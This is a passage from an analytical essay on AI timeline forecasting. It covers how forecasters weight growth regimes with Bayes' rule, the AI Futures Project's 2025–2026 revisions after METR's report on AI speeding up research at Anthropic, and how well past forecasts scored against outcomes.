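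Kokotajlo tried the same change with his inputs, and his date moved by five years, from 2029 to 2034. The difference from Lifland's result is probably due in part to the threshold. Lifland thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of roughly 125 years, while Kokotajlo's figure at the time was three years. Starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes, those targets are about 19 and 14 doublings away, and the extra five take far more time if doublings don't get easier. When Kokotajlo also switched to the faster recent doubling time of about four months, his date came back to 2030.

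Another set of runs on the website compared the inputs. Setting *d* to 0.99 gave an automated coder in January 2040. Leaving *d* unchanged and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. Raising the required horizon to the website's maximum could not delay the date that far, because an accelerating curve passes even very high thresholds shortly before it becomes infinite.

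These runs replace one assumption with another, which moves the forecast more than a plausible change in weights would. Setting *d* to 1 amounts to giving acceleration no weight, whereas Lifland gave it about 90%. A critic who gave it 70% would move the median only part of the way to 2042. In the three-curve example, removing acceleration delays the median by 21 months, while lowering its weight by ten percentage points delays it by about five months.

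A wide range matters only if both ends are believable. Thomas Kwa, who gave the range of 2028 to 2049 for *d* in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), later argued that the late end might already be ruled out. Under his assumptions, if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, it had automated 37.5% of their work. If the figure a year earlier was at most 20%, the odds that a given task was automated had grown at least 2.4-fold in a year. At that growth rate, AI would reach 99% automation in less than six years.

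### A forecast with no acceleration to weight

Kwa's own model has eight inputs instead of 33. It doesn't use the time horizon and has no built-in acceleration. In the model, the share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Human researchers concentrate on the rest, so automating half of the work doubles their output.

The model's median for 99% automation is still 2032. That is a different milestone from an automated coder, but a reader who rejects the case for acceleration can't conclude that the date must be decades away, because growing computing power and research automation provide another route to an early date.

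Most of the inputs have modest effects. The two that matter most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Setting the first near the top of its range moves the median to 2034. The second moves the median to 2036, but only if effective compute has to grow more than 37-fold. Even how credit is divided between labour and computing power makes little difference, because both are growing fast.

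One commenter found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. METR's note mentions an exception, in which progress "hits a wall". In that scenario, growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into performance. The model gives this scenario no weight, and changing its eight inputs within their stated ranges would not fully represent it.

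A reader can add the wall herself. If she gives it a probability of *p* and assumes that the milestone never arrives in that case, every probability in the model shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p*. Her new median is the date by which the original model gave a probability of

0.5/(1 − p).

With a 20% chance of a wall, the median date moves to the old 62.5th percentile, which is only slightly later than the old median if the model's dates are closely bunched. With a 40% chance, it moves to the 83rd percentile. At 50% it reaches the 100th percentile, and above 50% there is no median date.

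## How weights are revised when new evidence arrives

Bayes' rule, the multiply-and-rescale formula behind Bayesian model averaging, also works for a single new observation, such as a test score, a survey or an outside estimate of how fast a company is progressing. The forecaster has to be able to say how likely that observation was under each regime.

### One surprising score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives acceleration a weight of 10%, and a new model then scores far above the trend. She judges that such a score had a 20% chance under acceleration and 2% under each of the other regimes.

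| Growth regime | Old weight | Chance of the score | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continuation | 65% | 2% | 1.3% | 34% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 2% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Plateau | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Acceleration | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 53% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.8% | 100% |

The weight on acceleration rises from 10% to 53%. Only the ratio between the chances matters, so 40% and 4% would have given the same result. The calculation is quicker in odds. The old odds on acceleration were 1 to 9, and a score ten times as likely under acceleration makes them 10 to 9. The same score would raise Lifland's original 45% to 89%.

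The total of 3.8% is the score's probability under the whole mixture before it appeared. If the score had not appeared, the weight on acceleration would have fallen to 8.3%. A 3.8% chance of rising to 53% and a 96.2% chance of falling to 8.3% average out to 10%, the starting weight. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next quarter should therefore raise it now.

A second score of the same kind would raise the weight on acceleration from 53% to 92%, but only if it were independent evidence. Two benchmarks run on the same model are both affected by whatever made that model unusual, so multiplying the odds by ten for each would count some of the same evidence twice.

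### Zero weights and surprises that fit nothing

Under Bayes' rule, a regime with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because each update multiplies the existing weight. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a plateau no weight in April 2025, so even five years of flat time horizons would have left it at zero. A starting weight of 0.1% would rise to 50% after three separate observations, each ten times as likely on a plateau as otherwise. In practice, a forecaster who saw flat data would add a plateau to her model, but she would then be choosing its starting weight after seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what that weight should have been.

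Bayes' rule also compares only the regimes on the list. If all of them made an observation very unlikely, the new weights still sum to one, and the regime that fits least badly can end up with most of the weight. Suppose a forecaster gives 55% to steady growth, 40% to acceleration and 5% to "something else". She then sees an observation that had a 0.1% chance under steady growth, a 1% chance under acceleration and, she guesses, a 20% chance under something else. The weight on something else rises to 69%, and acceleration falls to 27%. If she had left out "something else", acceleration would have risen to 88%.

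The "something else" scenario has no arrival dates, so once it holds most of the weight, the forecaster needs a new model. She has to judge how unlikely an observation must be before she starts looking for one. Even when the model is right, a group that publishes dozens of forecasts will see a few events that had a 4% chance.

### The revisions from December to August

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times since it published its new model in December 2025. The first three rows below give median dates for an automated coder. The last row concerns a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers working without AI.

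| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model structure |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and parameters |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, with weights on each |
| November 2026 | During 2027 | During 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress |

In April the AI Futures Project updated its data by switching to METR's revised task set and adding results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The parameters also changed, with both forecasters using shorter doubling times and Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one.

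Kokotajlo's two parameters account for roughly the whole shift of about a year and a half in his median. The time a path takes is proportional to the length of its first doubling, so cutting that from 5.5 months to 4 shortens every path by 27%, whatever its curve. That takes about a year off a wait of nearly four years, and the lower requirement takes off about another six months. None of the changes on the project's list altered *d*, the curvature parameter, but a reader who saw only the new median might well have thought that he had put more weight on acceleration.

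The project also mentioned evidence that its model doesn't use. Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were still predicting that AI would soon automate their work. The project gave those predictions little weight because many other researchers expect a later date. But it pointed out that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so some researchers expecting one must count slightly in favour. The same reasoning applies in the example, where seeing no surprising score lowered the weight on acceleration.

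The main changes in August were to the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue to the existing method and weighted all three. They also began to simulate the training run that a company needs before new algorithms can improve its leading AI. This made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. They dropped the simplifying assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research, because it was becoming less accurate. Both medians moved about half a year earlier.

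New evidence doesn't always narrow a forecast. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that a year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but could easily increase it. If advanced AI starts to look further off, more probability moves into the long right tail, where computing power and staff grow more slowly and the possible dates spread over more years.

### METR's report on Anthropic

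The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

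The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

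Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

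Readers can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, so a reader who wants to update on the 80% figure has to judge how often METR is right about such things.

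The estimate was also less new than the reaction suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. A private version of Anthropic's risk report, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true factor might be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

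### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI doubles a company's overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the redacted parts.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

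Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, where the two are equally important,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With no extra computing power, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that labour is currently multiplied by ten, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in a day, but she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

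In August, Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 for coding alone, and Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. If Cotra is even roughly right, both estimates of the present speed-up were far too low, regardless of how the trend changes later.

### Keeping only the paths that match

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which also gives a speed-up of roughly 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

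Instead of building a new model straight away, the forecasters left the existing one and its input distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form. Every path starts with the same weight, and the forecaster multiplies it by one if the path matches the observation and by zero if it doesn't.

A filter of this kind revises weights and parameters together. In an invented example, a program draws 450 accelerating paths, 450 steady ones and 100 slowing ones. If 30 accelerating paths, five steady ones and no slowing ones match the observation, the weight on acceleration rises from 45% to 86%. The five matching steady paths will mostly have short doubling times, so the typical doubling time falls too. The weight on slowing drops to zero, although a larger simulation might have included a slowing path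 that matched.

The filtered model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months after publication. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the paths that reached 1.7 by November were rising even faster than 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year.

They compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
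|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The straight-line projection for it assumes that AI keeps progressing at its recent rate without further acceleration, and still reaches the milestone in 2027. Because the milestone is so close, assuming steady growth at that rate gives a date only months later than assuming continued acceleration. The November revision therefore depended mostly on AI's current level and rate of progress, and much less on the weights.

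The first method's date is earlier partly because the surviving paths include further automation and start from a higher level of skill. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's results of 20 November cast some doubt on that. The models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. It adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Halstead cited an early result in August that put AI level with human experts in research taste, but it came from tasks with checkable answers.

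As in August, the methods are less independent than they look because most rely on evidence from Anthropic, including its employees' self-reports. The filtered paths are also extreme outputs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but could not reach strong conclusions. Until they do, February 2027 is what the old model implies if its equations are right and only its typical inputs were wrong.

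In their final forecasts, which did not simply adopt that date, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher had been the end of 2028 in August, so his forecast moved at least a year earlier. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, since in August he didn't expect even an automated coder until January 2030.

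### One jump or a steeper line

The chart of Anthropic's scores can be read in more than one way. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether the jump with Claude Mythos Preview was the start of an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that scores jumped once at Mythos and that the slope was the same before and after. That argument is much harder to make with the unreleased models in METR's chart, because they continue above the old slope.

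dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment posted two days after the report, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched it quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score less than two points away from them. If, as dprkay suspects, they are versions of the same underlying models, they add little independent evidence. A slope of 1.63 is still a substantial acceleration, and it lies inside METR's range. But a forecaster who reads the chart this way would start the faster trend later and treat part of the past year's gain as unlikely to recur.

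Like the 2024 speed-up, METR's estimate can't show whether doubling times will keep getting shorter, because a single change to a faster steady rate would explain it about as well as continued acceleration. Only the hypothesis that there was no speed-up becomes clearly less likely.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the feedback loop one link at a time. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He revised the second only a little. A company that doubled its speed through labour alone can't have been short of computing power for experiments, but that shortage could still appear later. How to revise the third link depends on what caused the speed-up. Anyone who doubts that AI did it has to conclude that progress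 has become easier for the same effort.

Davidson therefore substantially revised the forecast of when AI will automate AI research, and moderately revised the forecast of whether progress will then keep accelerating. In a mixture of scenarios, this changes the components for reaching that milestone much more than the weight on runaway growth after it.

Other readers thought the forecasters had revised their forecasts too far or too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also argues that anyone who made a large revision in November had been ignoring what AI companies were already reporting. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report.

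### Evidence from other companies

If AI now speeds up AI research in general, other leading companies should see a speedup too, but METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models might mean that the rest of the industry has sped up less, although both of METR's explanations for the drop are about measurement.

Suppose another leading company reported that its models were still improving at their old, steady rate. The forecaster in the first example, who now puts 53% on acceleration, might judge this report half as likely under acceleration as under the other regimes. Her odds on acceleration would then fall from 10 to 9 down to 5 to 9, and her weight to 36%. The right likelihood ratio depends on what she is forecasting. A steady rate at a slower company matters less for forecasting the date of the first superhuman AI researcher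 than for forecasting the whole industry, because that date depends on the fastest company.

A steady growth rate also wouldn't prove that AI wasn't helping. AI might contribute a great deal while the rate stays level, if improvements are getting harder for people to find unaided.

### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

Greenblatt's forecasts moved in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. But companies had trained on a much larger scale without producing a very large jump, which counted against the fastest scenarios.

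In 2026 he revised the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's 50% time horizon on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times, where he had expected four times. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's. He concluded that AI was further along than he had thought and useful at a lower level of capability, so he also expected faster progress that year. He had misjudged how results on one set of tasks carry over to another, and reweighting growth curves would not have fixed that.

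Even so, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, though METR considered values as low as 1.3 unsurprising.

Another post from his organisation said in advance how a piece of evidence would change its author's forecast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to a report by Anthropic's staff of a fourfold gain in productivity. It argued that, for the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical employees work four times as fast without it. The post judged this very unlikely but said that accepting it would radically shorten the author's timelines. Cotra's estimate of ten in November measures the same thing, so anyone who accepts both her figure and the post's reasoning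 must also radically shorten their timelines.

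## Whether mixing has protected forecasters from anchoring and from naive extrapolation

If mixing scenarios has protected a forecaster from anchoring and naive extrapolation, outcomes should have fallen inside her intervals at the stated rate, or about eight times in ten for 80% intervals. Her past forecasts should also score better than two simple baselines, a forecast of no change and an extrapolation of a single trend.

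### Scoring a mixture

The *Brier score* is a common way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 on its questions.

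The forecaster in the 2030 example gave a 66% chance that AI could complete tasks longer than a working week. Someone who expects no change would give 0%, while someone who simply extends the seven-month trend would reach 128 hours and give 100%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if two-thirds of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
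| Single trend, 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mixture, 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Whatever happens, one of the rivals scores better than the mixture on this question. The mixture can score better than both only over many questions, and only if such events happen between 33% and 83% of the time. The *continuous ranked probability score* extends the same idea to forecasts of a number, such as a time horizon, by adding up the squared differences at every possible threshold.

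Checking whether intervals are calibrated takes many questions too. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals still has a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside them. The 12% holds only if the questions are independent, and AI questions aren't, because one unusually good model can push a dozen outcomes above their intervals.

### Todd's 18-month comparison

The broadest recent comparison is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In October he checked about 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He made his own formal forecasts for the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

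| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
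| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd calls this a small error, although 18 months is three times as long as they predicted.

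Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. If those trends have doubling times of seven and four months, they give 11-fold and 64-fold growth over two years, while the halfway value of 5.5 months gives 21-fold. A mixture with half its weight on each trend would have kept 64-fold growth as a serious possibility. Todd also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which neither trend includes.

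His tally is biased toward finding forecasts too slow, because he scored forecasts for December in October. By then AI could already have passed a predicted level, but a forecast that was too fast couldn't be proved wrong until December. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this bias to explain, but it matters where the forecast and the result are closer. For example, his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may yet prove too high.

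Only five of the formal forecasts he scores are his own. He calls them rushed, and three of the outcomes fell inside his intervals. If those were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time. Staying close to the present was also the right approach for employment and economic growth, where most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects. The comparison is weak evidence about mixing itself, since it mostly compares single best guesses with outcomes.

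### Forecasters who came closer

A different group did much better on some of the same material. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, who answered a survey predicting AI progress by the end of 2025. The starting values below include scores from OpenAI's o3 model that some early respondents hadn't seen.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
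|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on the first six measures, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, and did worse on public concern. For revenue, many respondents extended the usual trend of two- to threefold annual growth, which was too slow. Even from a corrected starting figure, that trend gives at most $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

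Some respondents made the opposite mistake and forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores that seem possible on its tasks. Others forecast SWE-bench Verified scores that were too high, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve.

Half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but their one-year forecasts were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected it later.

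Cotra's ten milestone forecasts for 2026 are easier to score as probabilities. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. Those probabilities imply about five successes. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by 13 August AI had beaten Pokémon, solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and proved new theorems that met her harder maths forecast in spirit. AI could probably also make a simple visual novel, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

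That is roughly four successes out of ten with four and a half months left. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities don't look bad.

Cotra's time horizon forecast fared worse. Her 80th percentile for the end of 2026 was 40 hours, but by March she expected more than 100. The forecast may never get an exact score, because METR's original tasks can't measure horizons that long.

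### Slow growth as an input

A forecaster who uses a sophisticated model can still anchor on the present, because she has to supply the model's inputs. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later put some of the participants' forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive.

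| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms, in factors of ten | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Current spending | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Over ten years, the highest rate in the superforecasters' range, 11% a year, multiplies spending by less than three, while the lowest rate in Epoch AI's range, 34%, multiplies it by almost 19.

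The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The tournament's rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, so a fast start followed by a long flat stretch would look like slow growth throughout. Epoch AI also had research that appeared after the tournament closed. But the forecasters' written reasons show anchoring. One team said its lower estimates started from the cost of present projects and applied a modest multiplier. Another thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. A third expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model.

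Adding growth regimes to the Direct Approach model would not have removed this error. If every regime starts from the same low rate of spending growth, even the accelerating one gives a date that is too late.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

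| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The true ratio must be far lower, because better language models raised all four outcomes.

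The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So the participants did not always underestimate change. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The institute also tested for both kinds of protection by comparing forecasts with a no-change rule and an extended trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Most of the questions weren't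 about AI, and the study combined different people's forecasts rather than different growth regimes.

Earlier contests show a similar split between kinds of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023, in which AI scores on tests such as MATH fell far into the optimistic tail of the forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. In a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

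### The pace of AI 2027

AI 2027 attaches dates to many of its predictions, so they can be checked against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated a pace for each one, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The individual results varied widely. In AI 2027, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

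The total was 58–66% when they averaged by category, but when they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. A preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%. The scenario eventually proved too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

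A pace below 100% means that events moved more slowly than in the scenario, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters' distribution was too early, because the scenario follows something close to their most likely path, not their median one. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

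In both versions, AI automates coding before December 2028, the median date from Lifland's model. The same evidence can therefore suggest that the scenario is too fast and that the forecast behind it is too slow.

A test of the mixture has to use its probabilities. Lifland's published weights and inputs allow a rough test on one number, the 80% time horizon in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The calculation starts from 15 minutes in April 2025, keeps the earlier lognormal spread of 0.5 around a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaves out research automation.

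| Forecast for April 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 minutes |
| Single trend, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes |
| Single trend, doubling every 4.5 months | 95 minutes |
| Lifland's three curves, mixed | 101 minutes (80% interval: 40 minutes to 12.5 hours) |
| Outcome | 186 minutes |

The outcome falls at about the 70th percentile of the mixture. METR's new tasks may have raised the outcome. If they raised it by 55%, as they did GPT-5's 50% horizon, the equivalent result on the old tasks would be at about the 57th percentile. Either way, the interval contains the outcome, and the mixture's median is much closer to it than a forecast of no change or an extrapolation of METR's long-run trend.

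But the mixture's median is hardly better than a single trend with the same doubling time. After a year, the central slowing, steady and accelerating paths reach 84, 95 and 115 minutes, so the weights on them barely affect the median. Nearly all of the improvement over METR's trend came from choosing a doubling time of 4.5 months. The interval also covers a 19-fold range, so the outcome was likely to fall inside it.

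The weights will be easier to test in the spring of 2028, because by then the three central paths will be far apart, at 18 hours, 64 hours and almost 10,000 hours.

### Benchmarks and work inside companies

Whether a forecast was too slow also depends on what counts as progress. Naam compares time horizon forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does tasks in their own work. At 80% reliability, the horizons he estimates from the leading models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implies.

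A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. AI has kept pace with forecasts on METR's tasks, which are tidier than daily work, so this factor doesn't show that those forecasts were wrong. But a reader who used them to predict what AI could do inside a company would have extrapolated naively.

Mixing growth regimes does not protect forecasters from a gap between the measure and real work, because all four regimes describe the same measure and the gap affects them all alike. They need a separate distribution for the size of the gap, and perhaps another for how quickly it changes.

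### Combining growth curves in other fields

Forecasters in other fields have combined curves for decades, and there is better evidence that it works there. In *Technological Forecasting*, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam (1998) collected 29 growth models that researchers had recommended for predicting the spread of new technologies. They sorted the models into three classes according to when growth begins to slow, then tested them on simulated data. They could identify the right class more easily than the best model. The combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than the individual ones.

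This supports mixing when several curves fit about equally well, as they do for METR's data. But the evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers decide how the technology grows, so it can't show how often a real technology departs from all 29 curves.

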